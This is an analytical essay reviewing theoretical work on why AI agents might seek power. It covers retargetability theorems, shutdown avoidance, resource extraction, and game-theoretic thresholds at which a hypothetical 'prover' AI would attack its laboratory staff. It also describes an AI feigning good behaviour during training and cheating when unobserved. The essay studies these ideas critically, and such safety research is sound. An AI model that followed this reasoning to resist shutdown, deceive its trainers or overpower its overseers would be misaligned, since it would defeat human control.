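*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. An agent is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

In their example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or escape and eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Two of these settings give the 10 to death and four give it to a fruit, so twice as many favour survival. Their theorem generalises this count. If each setting that leads to death can be matched with *n* settings that lead to survival, with none counted twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

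This holds even if the agent isn't clever. It also applies to a program that takes a number from one to six as its setting and walks into the ghost only when the number is one, so it survives on five of the six settings. It doesn't apply to a program that always walks into the ghost, because no setting can redirect it.

A randomly chosen goal tends to make an agent seek survival only if the goal is about the consequences of its actions. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose that climbing down the ladder is the only one that doesn't lead to death. If random rewards are attached to the moves themselves, an agent that picks the best-rewarded move will choose a fatal one four times out of five. But climbing down is the best first move under most reward functions that depend on what is on the screen much later, because a living player can reach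 many more screens than a dead one.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods produce more retargetable agents. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rewards outside that room could not influence what it learned. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch a sword instead of a key if its trainers swap the rewards for the two. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli thought reinforcement learning agents were not yet dangerous in this way because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown.

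Training also rules out many goals, since an agent trained to fetch keys is unlikely to have a goal that would have made it ignore them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to allow for this. They consider a trained agent in a new situation where it could be shut down, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state that the agent can reach and return to repeatedly. The swap doesn't change any reward the agent received in training, so the goals before and after it fit that training equally well. The voting argument therefore applies to the goals that remain after training.

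The model adds a further reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown gives a reward only once while the other state gives one at every step. Suppose each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous one's. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 10 in total, so the one-time reward for shutdown must be more than 10 to beat it. If each reward counted for only half as much as the one before, the shutdown reward would need to be only more than 2. The result therefore assumes that the agent gives enough weight to the future.

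### Resources in places the agent does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) examine what an agent would do with a part of the world that its goal ignores. They don't use random goals. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent can act in each one separately. Resources determine which actions are available, and some actions produce more resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every final state there the same value.

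In the paper's toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it but yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region that reads 000 and is indifferent to one that reads 101. If it leaves the second region alone, it can get at most one 1, by burning one 0 in the first region and using the energy to flip another. If it burns all three bits in the second region, it has enough energy to turn the first into 111.

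Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this more generally. If some course of action in the ignored region returns all the resources it uses and produces extra, and the extra lets the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little. For example, if the difference between the best and worst states there is worth at most 10 to the agent, and the resources would add 12 elsewhere, it takes them. Caring more about the region might not help the people who live there, since the agent would arrange it to suit its own values, which could be very different from theirs.

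Several assumptions make this result easier to prove. Extra resources never harm the agent, and neither does the time spent gathering them, because only the final state counts. The agent always finds the best possible plan. It is also not part of the environment it acts on, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent its death only crudely, and their theorems are about acquiring resources more than survival.

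Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to criticise the idea that a powerful AI would leave people alone because there is so much more energy in space. An agent that can gather resources in space can also gather them on Earth, so the argument works only if taking Earth's resources would use up more than the agent gained. They find that implausible, noting that each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. This is a good reply to the claim that abundance alone would protect people. But whether the resources would be worth taking depends on what people could do to stop the agent and on what else it values, and the theorem doesn't settle either question.

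### Valuable to have and rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow agrees with Thorstad that something can be valuable for an agent to have without being rational for it to pursue. Thorstad's bank robbery example was about an agent's other values, while Gallow puts more weight on the drawbacks of the pursuit and the chance of failure. For example, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind or invent new technology first, because that would only delay the milk.

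Gallow rejects the reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that doing so would nearly always be worthwhile. He argues that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. He has a point, but it is weaker when the drawback is the time and energy spent, because an agent that needs less of both to get the same result has less reason to hold back from acquiring resources, whatever else it wants to use that time and energy for.

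Gallow asks what an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, would rationally pursue if her desires were drawn at random. No outcome is favored in the draw, and learning how much she wants one outcome gives no information about how much she wants the others. Unlike Turner and colleagues, or Benson-Tilsen and Soares, he lets her desires cover how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. If Sia wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, she might object to pausing to turn humanity into computers, even if this would give her more digits in the end. Gallow considers this approach more realistic because a real agent could care about how outcomes come about.

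He proves that if Sia has a single choice between two acts, her random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other, even if one would make her rich and the other would leave her with nothing. A tendency can appear only when there are three or more acts, or when one choice leads to another.

### Three biases

Gallow finds that random desires do favour three kinds of choice.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts have certain results, and a third leads to one of two other results on the toss of a coin. If the strengths of her desires for the results are drawn at random from the same bell curve, she picks each of the certain acts about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%. She values the coin toss at the average of two random numbers. That average tends to be closer to the middle than a single random number, so it is less often the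 highest of the three. Gallow sees no reason to think this favours gathering resources. It might even count against self-improvement, since Sia can't easily predict what a cleverer version of herself would do.

She also tends to keep her desires as they are. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. The three possible results are that she keeps her desires and gets the first prize, keeps them and gets the second, or changes them and gets the first. If each is equally likely to be the one she wants most, she keeps her desires two times out of three. This supports one item on Bostrom's list, goal-content integrity, and Gallow thinks the same reasoning should apply to many other decisions. He accepts that an agent like this might not let people shut it down to change its desires.

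The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later, which comes closest to what Turner and colleagues proved. Gallow illustrates it with a game in which Sia can take the prize on offer each day, ending the game, or wait for the next one. With five prizes, one per day, she has five possible plans: take the first prize, wait one day and take the second, and so on. Only one plan takes a prize on the first day, so if she is equally likely to prefer any of them, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

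This is the same calculation as for a robot with one way to be off and four ways to be on. But Sia has no desire to keep playing. She is equally likely to end up with any of the five prizes, and she waits on the first day only because four of them come later.

### Russian roulette

A bias towards having more choices later can even shorten an agent's life. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, so the bias favours roulette.

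Suppose the game has at most four rounds. Sia has five possible plans: she can play zero, one, two, three or four rounds, then stop if she is still alive. If she is equally likely to prefer each plan, there is an 80% chance that she picks up the gun. Her chance of dying is zero if she plans to play no rounds, about 17% if she plans to play one, and about 52% if she plans to play all four. The average across the five plans is 28%, even though she could have guaranteed her survival by not playing.

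Each extra round leaves more to chance, so the first bias works in the opposite direction, and the exact figure of 80% depends on treating the plans as equally likely. The example also assumes that Sia cares about how she survives. If she cared only about whether she was alive or dead at the end, surviving after two rounds would be no better or worse than surviving without playing. She would then take the safe option whenever she preferred to live, which would be half the time, and the bias would disappear.

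The dispute therefore depends a good deal on how broad an agent's goals are. Gallow is right that agents can care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself, and people often do. But an agent is very strange if every detail of how it reaches an outcome can matter to it as much as the outcome. With most randomly chosen desires of this kind, it would treat surviving after two rounds and surviving after three as completely unrelated outcomes. Few tasks that anyone would give an AI involve desires like these.

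The example still shows that having more choices is different from being more likely to survive. Taking a job that might kill you can open up more possibilities than staying at home. For the robot, surviving and having more choices went together only because shutdown left it no further choices.

Gallow applies the same caution to the idea that Sia would get rid of people. They might threaten to switch her off, which would leave her with fewer choices. But other agents also tend to create decisions for her to make, so a world without them might contain fewer choices too. He also points out that an act can be more likely than another without being likely. For example, people who pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

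### How much power, and for which agents

Thorstad's objection that the general argument leaves open how much power an agent would pursue also applies to the theorems. He argues that AI would threaten humanity in the way people fear only if many agents pursued power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, and that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that they would. For example, the robot with three rooms avoids shutdown 75% of the time whether this means stepping out of someone's reach or burning down the building, as long as its goal ignores the difference. The theorem doesn't show that real agents' goals would ignore it.

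An AI's goals could also be slightly wrong without being dangerous. Thorstad's example is a system that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea. He thinks the goals would have to be much more extreme to lead to catastrophe. The agent might hardly care about people losing control of their future, or it might care so much about something else that it would accept this loss.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that random goals favour power. He points out that the earlier theorems rely on particular assumptions about goals, such as rewards that add up over time, or about the situations an agent faces. He instead uses decision trees, which branch at the agent's choices and at chance events and end in outcomes that the agent can rank in any way. He draws the agent's utilities at random, without favouring any outcome or ruling out any set of utilities. He concludes that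 power is useful for most goals, under several definitions of power, but that this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do.

Options can't always be ranked by how much power they give an AI. Suppose an AI could have either a small computer for a year or a huge one for a day. The small one would be more useful if the AI wanted to monitor a volcano, and the huge one if it wanted to crack a code. Tarsney proves that in many situations no general measure of power that is useful for most goals can rank the options, so predicting the AI's choice requires some knowledge of its goals.

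He thinks predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could do at least as well as in any other position, whatever it wanted. This matters because the most worrying scenarios involve such agents. But the argument requires defining outcomes without including how they were reached, which Gallow refuses to do. If an agent wants a world in which nobody has seized power, seizing it makes that outcome impossible, however much the agent can do afterwards.

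### From random goals to trained ones

Developers choose an AI's rewards to get particular behaviour, rather than drawing its goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this matters, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are random, but thinks it fair to object that training her for a task would make her more likely to want to do it.

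The theorems can still provide a starting point. In the robot's case, one random goal favours shutdown for every three that favour staying on. If training made each shutdown-favouring goal 27 times as likely as each of the others, the odds would become 27 to 3, and the robot would accept shutdown 90% of the time. With 999 ways to stay on, training would have to make the shutdown-favouring goals about 9,000 times as likely for the same result. The outcome therefore depends on the number of ways to stay on and also on the strength of training, which the theorems don't address.

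*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could also reinforce goals that lead to power-seeking. An AI with such a goal might realise that its supervisors will penalise bad behaviour, and so behave well throughout training. It would earn high rewards, which would strengthen the goal that made it behave well. Once it recognised that training was over, it might start to seek power openly. This is possible in principle, but the AI must already have such a goal, one that is far-reaching, and understand its own training well enough to hide the goal.

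Thorstad expects training to go wrong less drastically. He accepts that agents sometimes learn the wrong goal, and gives the example of one that was rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered and put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. But he argues that many of the known examples involve very simple systems, and that a model trained on text about nearly every human activity has a much better idea of what people mean. This is a good reason not to expect a language model to make the tomato agent's mistake, but, like GPT-4o's refusal to spread tumours, it is weaker evidence of what the model would pursue.

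The agent that hoarded keys showed that a system may not pursue what its trainers rewarded. Turner and Tadepalli accept this but suggest that different rewards would probably still produce different goals, just as changing what a person finds rewarding would presumably change their priorities. If so, their theorem would apply to the training process, but they describe this step as speculation.

Krakovna and Kramar's argument depends least on goals being random, because it considers only goals that fit the training. But it involves swapping the reward for shutdown with another reward, which works only if the swap changes nothing in training. If trainers repeatedly shut an agent down and reward it for cooperating, the swap would change the rewards the agent received, so the argument doesn't apply to shutdowns of that kind. It could still apply to a shutdown unlike any the agent has experienced,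 such as one that would permanently end a project it has been running for months. We can't determine by counting goals whether the agent would treat this as an ordinary shutdown, because that depends on how its training carries over to new situations.

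## When an agent would cooperate, stay apart or remove others

The theorems assume an agent's surroundings are fixed, but other agents respond to what it does. An agent with no social motive treats them according to what they can offer it, what they can do to it, and how long it expects to deal with them.

### Fighting or cooperating

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drives are less threatening in an AI that might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. In his account, the likelihood of aggression depends mainly on what the AI expects to get from cooperating, compared with what it would get from a successful or failed attack.

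Suppose the prover would control 100 units of computing power if it took over the laboratory, and none if it tried and failed, because the staff would delete it. If it cooperates, the staff let it use 60. If its utility is the number of units it has, an attack that succeeds with probability *p* has an expected utility of 100*p*, so it attacks only if *p* is above 60%.

The prover needs a higher chance of victory to justify an attack if each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose its utility is the square root of the number of units. Victory is then worth 10, cooperation about 7.75 and defeat 0, so it needs about a 77% chance of victory. The threshold rises because the 60 units from cooperation give it most of the utility of 100, and an attack puts all 60 at risk.

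A small loss of power can therefore make an AI much safer. The prover with the 60% threshold attacks if it has a 70% chance of winning, and it usually succeeds. If its chance is 50%, it doesn't attack, so the chance of a successful attack falls to zero rather than to 50%. As Shulman argues, an AI with a poorer chance of success also has less motive to try.

If nobody can build reliably safe AIs, Shulman suggests building ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy. A prover with no use for more than 60 units would gain nothing from taking over the laboratory. Like Bostrom's paperclip-maker, though, it might still want to be more certain of keeping what it has. Shulman also suggests that people commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. If the staff offered 80 units instead of 60, the threshold would rise to 80%.

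However, the prover has to believe the offer. If it sees an even chance that the staff will break their word and delete it, the offer of 80 is worth only 40 to it, and the threshold falls to 40%. If it expects to be deleted next month whatever it does, cooperating is worth almost nothing, and even a very small chance of winning may be enough.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also treats the choice as cooperation or confrontation, but counts disabling an off switch as confrontation. By that standard, an AI could confront people without trying to defeat them, and minor acts can be worthwhile at a much lower chance of success. If the prover could steal 5 units and would lose only 1 if it failed, a 17% chance of success would be enough.

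The prover's chance of winning can also change. Suppose it has a 30% chance today and expects a 90% chance after an upgrade next year. It then has a reason to cooperate until the upgrade and attack afterwards. Staff who realize this have a reason to delete it first, and if it expects that, it has less reason to wait. Both sides might prefer a lasting agreement, but the staff have little reason to believe a promise that the prover will want to break once it is stronger.

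### Dealing with the same partner again

Most dealings don't end in one decisive fight. Suppose the prover and another AI each decide every day whether to share their best lemma. If both share, each gets 3 points, and if both withhold, each gets 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. On any single day, withholding gives a higher score whatever the other AI does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two AIs that care only about their own scores therefore both withhold and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

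Retaliation can change this if they expect to keep meeting. Suppose each AI shares until the other withholds, and then never shares again. Let *d* be the weight that the prover gives to the next day compared with today, so that *d* = 0.9 means tomorrow's points count for 90% as much as today's. Sharing every day is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Withholding is worth 5 today and 1 on every later day, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Sharing is at least as good when

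3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 0.5. The prover gains 2 points on the day it cheats and loses 2 on every day after that, so cheating doesn't pay if tomorrow counts for at least half as much as today.

The weight also has to reflect the chance that there will be another day. If the prover values tomorrow's points at 90% of today's but sees only a 50% chance that the other AI will still be running, *d* is 0.45 and it withholds. Even with a high weight, cooperation may not begin, because if each AI expects the other to withhold forever, neither gains by being the only one to share.

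A known last day can make cooperation collapse. Suppose the staff announce that they will switch off the second AI on Friday. Nobody can retaliate after Friday, so both AIs withhold that day. They then have nothing to gain by sharing on Thursday, because both will withhold on Friday whatever happens. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so they never share. Humans often return favours even when they don't expect to meet again, but these AIs have no motive to.

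Cheating can also be worthwhile if the other side rarely notices. With *d* at 0.9, the prover loses 18 points in total to permanent retaliation, more than the 2 it gains by cheating. But its partner may be unable to tell whether the prover withheld a lemma or found nothing that day. If the partner catches only one case in ten, the expected loss is 1.8 points, which is less than the gain, so the prover cheats.

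When one agent is much stronger, retaliation may not hurt it enough to deter it. If the prover would still get 2.5 points a day without its partner's help, *d* has to be at least 0.8 for sharing to be the better choice. If it would get 3 by itself, no amount of patience makes sharing better. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports a talk in which Joshua Fox made a similar point. Fox said that instrumental benevolence results from other agents' capacity to monitor, punish and reward, and that people might be unable to do this to a superintelligence.

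### When others are no longer needed

At present the prover depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, which makes victory less valuable. If taking over the laboratory left nobody to maintain the servers, and only 50 of the 100 units kept working, the prover would do better with the 60 it gets by cooperating, even if it were certain to win. This dependence protects people only until machines can do the maintenance.

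Copying also makes other agents less necessary. A person who needs help has to find somebody else, who will have their own aims, while a program can run another copy of itself. Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might also swap memories and download skills, making a population of them more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. If copies of the prover want theorems proved, no matter who proves them, they can divide the work without paying or threatening each other. This depends on the goal, since copies of a chess robot that each want to win games *themselves* would be rivals from the start.

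Economists have a well-known reason to expect trade even when one party is better at everything. Suppose the prover can repair a server in one minute, but could use that minute to prove a theorem worth $2. A technician needs an hour for the same repair. The prover still gains by paying her anything less than $2 to do it, because it can then prove the theorem instead. The technician has a comparative advantage in repairs, meaning that she gives up less than the prover does by doing them.

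But then she can earn at most $2 an hour. If she needs $10 an hour to live on, the trade doesn't support her, even though it benefits both of them. Copying the prover could reduce her wage further. If a copy could do the repair with five cents' worth of computing, the prover would have no reason to pay her more than five cents for it.

The theory of comparative advantage also assumes that both parties keep what they own, so it compares trading with not trading, but not with theft. A prover with no social motive would prefer to take the energy and land that support the technician if they would yield more theorems under its control than her repairs do, unless somebody could make theft the worse option. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent extracts resources from regions it doesn't care about under this same condition.

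### The case for cooperation

Mark Waser, an AI researcher, thinks these considerations favour sociability in the long run. *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser, 2014) restates an argument he first made in 2008 against Omohundro's comparison of AIs with sociopaths. He argues that any intelligence with enough foresight will realise that refusing help and ignoring other people's interests works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He cites humans as evidence. He also includes community among the goals that help with almost any other, whereas Bostrom's list of five does not.

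A LessWrong post, *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, argues that a community does best by punishing members who behave unethically, even if only by no longer helping them. Each member therefore has a reason to behave ethically, because doing so brings help, prevents interference and furthers its own goals. In the repeated game, this means the whole community retaliates. Cheating is then harder, because a cheat can't simply move on to a neighbour who hasn't heard about it.

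Village justice works only if the villagers can harm an offender. According to Waser, Fox and Shulman (2010) replied in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* by asking what would happen if an AI were too powerful for humans to threaten. Waser answers that a group of diverse agents will outperform a single enormous one. He concludes that sociability will "always *eventually*" become a stronger drive than sociopathy, even if no one can threaten the AI.

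This argument has some merit, since a copy of the prover would probably miss the same errors in a proof that the original missed. But it only gives the AI a reason to want different minds nearby, which needn't be human. A capable AI might build a varied group of assistants and choose their goals to suit itself. Even if the AI eventually became sociable, it could do irreversible harm first. Waser concedes that a badly designed AI could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem. To prevent this, he proposes supplementing foresight with moral emotions that AIs can't modify, including a rule that no AI will want to be without peers.

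Brennan-Marquez is similarly hopeful. In *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, he uses examples from biology to argue that a powerful AI whose goals differed from ours would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Humans could exterminate bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Ethiopian wolves leave young gelada monkeys alone, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. Swimmers usually avoid jellyfish instead of trying to wipe them out, and people give plankton almost no thought.

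An AI might likewise find people useful. Brennan-Marquez suggests that if it wanted a rare orchid, it could build robots to search for the plant or get people to do it. Katja Grace has asked why humans don't trade with ants, which could do useful work in small and dangerous spaces. Brennan-Marquez answers that humans can't communicate with ants, whereas an AI could communicate with people. This removes one obstacle to trade, but the AI would still have no reason to pay people more than it would cost to do the work another way.

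Brennan-Marquez anticipates the objection that an AI would be far more capable than any animal in his examples. He replies that greater capability makes it easier to eliminate a rival but also easier to avoid or cooperate with one, so capability alone is no reason to expect elimination. Suppose removing a rival takes 1,000 units of effort once, while avoiding it takes 10 units a year. Avoidance then takes less total effort for the first hundred years, and this remains true if new technology lets the agent do either with a tenth of the effort.

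This reply doesn't account for how far ahead the agent plans. An AI that expects to operate for 10,000 years would use 100,000 units on avoidance at the original rates, so it would do better to remove the rival. Patience sustains cooperation when two agents have to keep dealing with each other, but it can also make removing a rival for good more attractive to an agent that can do it.

The biological examples are also a doubtful guide to how often things turn out well. Humans ignore most ocean species partly because they want nothing from the places where those species live, so the examples are less informative about species whose habitat people want to farm. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that many rainforest species have suffered from human indifference. He also accepts that an AI determined to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere might doom civilisation, while one devoted to the game of Go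 might barely affect it. He treats some forms of domestication as acceptable, and suggests that an AI might in some sense "farm" people and leave them better off. Even if he is right that extermination is unlikely, some outcomes he counts as non-catastrophic would leave humans with little control over their future.

### The case for removing rivals

Bostrom's remark that an agent would often have reason to eliminate threats is easiest to defend when other agents can interfere with its goal. The laboratory's staff can switch off the prover, retrain it or give its processors to another project. They could also build a second AI with a different goal, so they might threaten the prover even if they were too weak to fight it themselves.

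*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI that was truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all life that originated on Earth. A comment on the post disputes how much an AI would gain from this, and argues that killing people to win a conflict is most plausible for a weak AI. Even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. A very slight preference for people to live or die would then matter more than the threat they posed.

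Together with Shulman's argument, this suggests that an AI has the strongest motive to remove people as a threat when it has an intermediate level of power. A very weak AI would probably lose if it tried, and a very powerful one could contain people with almost no effort. An AI in between might have a good chance of winning now and reason to fear what people would do if it waited.

The comment's figures matter only if the AI cares about people at least slightly. An AI that was exactly indifferent would give up nothing to keep people alive, however little it took. The figures don't show whether training would leave an AI with even a slight preference for keeping people alive.

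Other AIs might be more serious rivals than people. Suppose two AIs have equal chances of winning a fight over 100 units of resources, and the fight would destroy 20 of them. Each would get 40 units on average by fighting and 50 by splitting the resources evenly, so both prefer a deal if they can trust each other to keep it. Bostrom suggests that agents able to modify their goals flexibly and transparently could enforce deals by doing so. People can't rewrite their own motives in this way, so such AIs might find it easier to make agreements with each other than with humans. This is a theoretical possibility, separate from any coordination researchers observe among current AI agents.

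A peaceful deal can also be bad for the weaker side. If one AI had a 90% chance of winning the same fight, it would expect 72 units from fighting and would reject any deal that gave it less. The other side could then keep at most 28, and its share would usually shrink as the stronger AI's advantage grew.

### Whether calculation can replace friendship

Cooperation is often useful, but an AI might cooperate without developing a liking for company. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on the dangers of AI, make this kind of argument in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main example is curiosity. Humans investigate things partly because they enjoy finding out, but the useful part of curiosity is getting information worth having. A mind could estimate the value of information and seek it without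 any enjoyment.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could notice that investigating oddities is sometimes useful and make doing so a policy. They are answering the objection that curiosity sometimes brings benefits nobody could have calculated, as when somebody digs up an odd patch of ground for no good reason and finds treasure. The machine might always look into strange squawking noises, for example, but examine discoloured ground only when that took little effort. It could then adjust the policy as it learned what worked.

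They also doubt that anyone could persuade such a machine to adopt human feelings by pointing out how pleasant those feelings are. An AI that wanted only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes would decline, because it would make fewer cubes if it sought happiness.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they could make the same argument about friendship, and much of it does apply. The prover could keep a record of which colleagues had been helpful, and stay in touch with others who might become useful later. It could do both without feeling lonely. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to chess, where a good player protects pawns without being fond of them. But a good player also sacrifices pawns to win, so a purely calculated friendship is less reassuring than the ordinary kind.

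But friendship differs from curiosity because a partner's behaviour may depend on why it thinks you are cooperating, whereas buried treasure stays where it is whatever the digger's motives are. If the prover shares lemmas only while it benefits from sharing, a partner that knows this has no reason to trust it on the last day. Suppose instead that two AIs each care about the other's points as much as their own. If the other AI shares, sharing is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and withholding is worth 5 + 0 = 5. If the other withholds, sharing is worth 0 + 5 = 5 and withholding is worth 1 + 1 = 2. So both AIs share even if they will meet only once.

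A social motive can therefore make cooperation possible between agents that wouldn't cooperate if each considered only its own goal. An AI might have a strategic reason to acquire such a motive if others could verify that it had done so. If they couldn't, pretending might work just as well. Bostrom suggests making promise-keeping a final goal instead, which would solve part of the same problem, but an AI could keep every promise without liking anyone or wanting company. Fox and Shulman consider whether intelligence could make an AI benevolent because benevolence is directly useful to it, because it acquires lasting benevolent dispositions, or because it comes to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge these routes insufficient or unlikely in highly intelligent AIs without deliberate design. An AI that no longer needed partners would also have little reason to change its goals to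 win their trust.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that every AI will calculate this way. They allow that language models may end up with some instrumental strategies mixed into their final goals, as humans did. They also think an AI that began with a drive like curiosity might replace it with something more efficient. That possibility is less convincing for companionship if the AI values company as a final goal. Replacing that goal would deprive the AI of something it wanted, so it would have the same reason to keep its friends as the other AI had to keep making titanium cubes.

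## How humans came to need company

People keep friends who are no longer useful to them, and they seek company when they have nothing in particular to gain from it. Natural selection probably produced much of this, even though a gene spreads only if it leaves more copies of itself than its rivals do. Biologists have worked out several ways that helping others could spread the genes behind it. Why the helping comes with a feeling is a separate question, since an animal might have managed by calculation alone.

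### Helping relatives

The biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, worked out when a gene that makes its carrier help others will spread. Close relatives often carry copies of the same gene because they inherited it from a shared ancestor. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance of this. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Biologists now write Hamilton's rule as

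*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result.

Suppose a bird gives an alarm call that also makes a hawk more likely to notice the caller. On average the caller loses 0.1 offspring and a nearby sibling gains 0.3. Relatedness (*r*) between siblings is 0.5, so *r* × *b* is 0.15, which is more than 0.1, and a gene for calling spreads. If the neighbour is a cousin, *r* is only 0.125, so *r* × *b* is about 0.04 and the gene tends to disappear. For siblings the benefit must be more than twice the loss. Hamilton wrote that in a world that followed his model exactly, nobody would die to save any one other person, but everybody would die to save more than two brothers or more than eight first cousins.

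The same arithmetic applies to taking from relatives. A gene for robbing a sibling can spread if the robber gains more than half of what the sibling loses, and for a cousin the threshold is an eighth. Hamilton noted that a gene can even benefit when its carrier deprives many distant relatives for a small advantage. His rule therefore predicts restraint within families and very little towards everyone else.

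Hamilton's simplified model assumes random mating and slow selection, and he said it doesn't apply to new mutations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* says the theory has come under renewed criticism in recent years.

The rule also doesn't specify what the helper feels, if anything. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal to defend her sisters in the hive, she tears out her sting and dies. Biologists call this altruism because it benefits others while reducing the bee's own reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that the term doesn't require a conscious intention to help.

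### Exchanging favours

Animals also help others that are not their relatives. Robert Trivers explained this in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) by the chance that the other animal will later return the favour. If a favour lowers the giver's expected offspring by 1 and raises the receiver's by 5, two animals that each do the other one favour both end up 4 ahead. In the simplest models, such an exchange can evolve when the chance of another meeting is greater than the giver's loss divided by the receiver's gain, which here is 20%.

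The same logic applies to the two AIs that share lemmas, except that animals gain offspring instead of points. The weakness is also the same, since an animal that accepts favours and never returns them does best of all unless something stops it. Trivers showed how selection can work against such cheats, and applied his model to animals that clean parasites off others, to warning cries in birds, and to humans.

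Trivers suggested that in humans, friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust, aspects of guilt and moralistic aggression (anger at people who behave unfairly) are adaptations that regulate the exchange. Anger makes cheating less rewarding, and guilt can push a cheat to repair a relationship before losing it. He explained suspicion, hypocrisy and some dishonesty in the same way, and thought everyone has both altruistic and cheating tendencies.

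These emotions help with the last-day problem from the repeated game. A person who would feel guilty still has a reason to be fair when nobody can retaliate afterwards, and people who know this can trust her earlier.

It is hard to show that human emotions arose this way. The Stanford entry on the evolution of altruism calls this area "largely speculative", because a model can show how a motive could evolve without providing much evidence that it did. Our ancestors may not have had enough repeated one-to-one dealings to fit the familiar models.

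### Why a feeling instead of a calculation

An animal that worked out whether to help another would need to know how closely related they are, how likely the other is to return the favour, and whether others will punish a refusal. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, argue that these things are too hard to estimate and combine for any animal to do it well in general. Selection therefore favours shortcuts that are good enough most of the time. For example, a brain might develop so that the sound of a crying baby sets off an urge to soothe the baby.

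The urge to comfort babies shows how a useful behaviour can become a final goal. The urge spread because it kept babies alive, and those babies often carried the genes for it. But the adult who picks up a baby wants it to stop suffering. She isn't thinking about genes or deriving this wish from some other aim, and she would have it even if she knew the baby was no relation.

Birds show how simple the trigger can be. Hamilton's *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964) discusses the zoologist Niko Tinbergen's observations of herring gulls, which accept a strange chick in the nest for the first two or three days after hatching but drive strange chicks away by the end of the first week. By then the chicks have started to move about, so a chick in the nest is less certain to be the gull's own. Sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to recognise their young within four days.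 Noddies, which nest in trees, never do. They don't need to, because a chick is unlikely to wander into the wrong tree.

A motive tied to a trigger can outlast the conditions that made it useful. If our ancestors rarely had friendly contact with outsiders, a general concern for whoever was nearby would mostly have benefited relatives and people likely to return favours. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who sends money to help children in Darfur, though they will never repay her. She may be acting on this old concern even though it no longer helps her genes, much as people still have a taste for fatty food. The entry adds that her generosity might come from moral reflection instead.

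Piccinini and Schulz admit that there is no consensus on whether anyone ever helps purely for another's sake. Some psychologists think that people who help want something for themselves. In one version of this view, empathy is selfish because helping makes the helper feel better. Piccinini and Schulz reject that version as confused, probably because it mistakes what happens when a person gets what she wants for the thing she wanted. Someone who feels relieved when her child recovers wanted the recovery, and would not have been content with a pill that brought only the relief.

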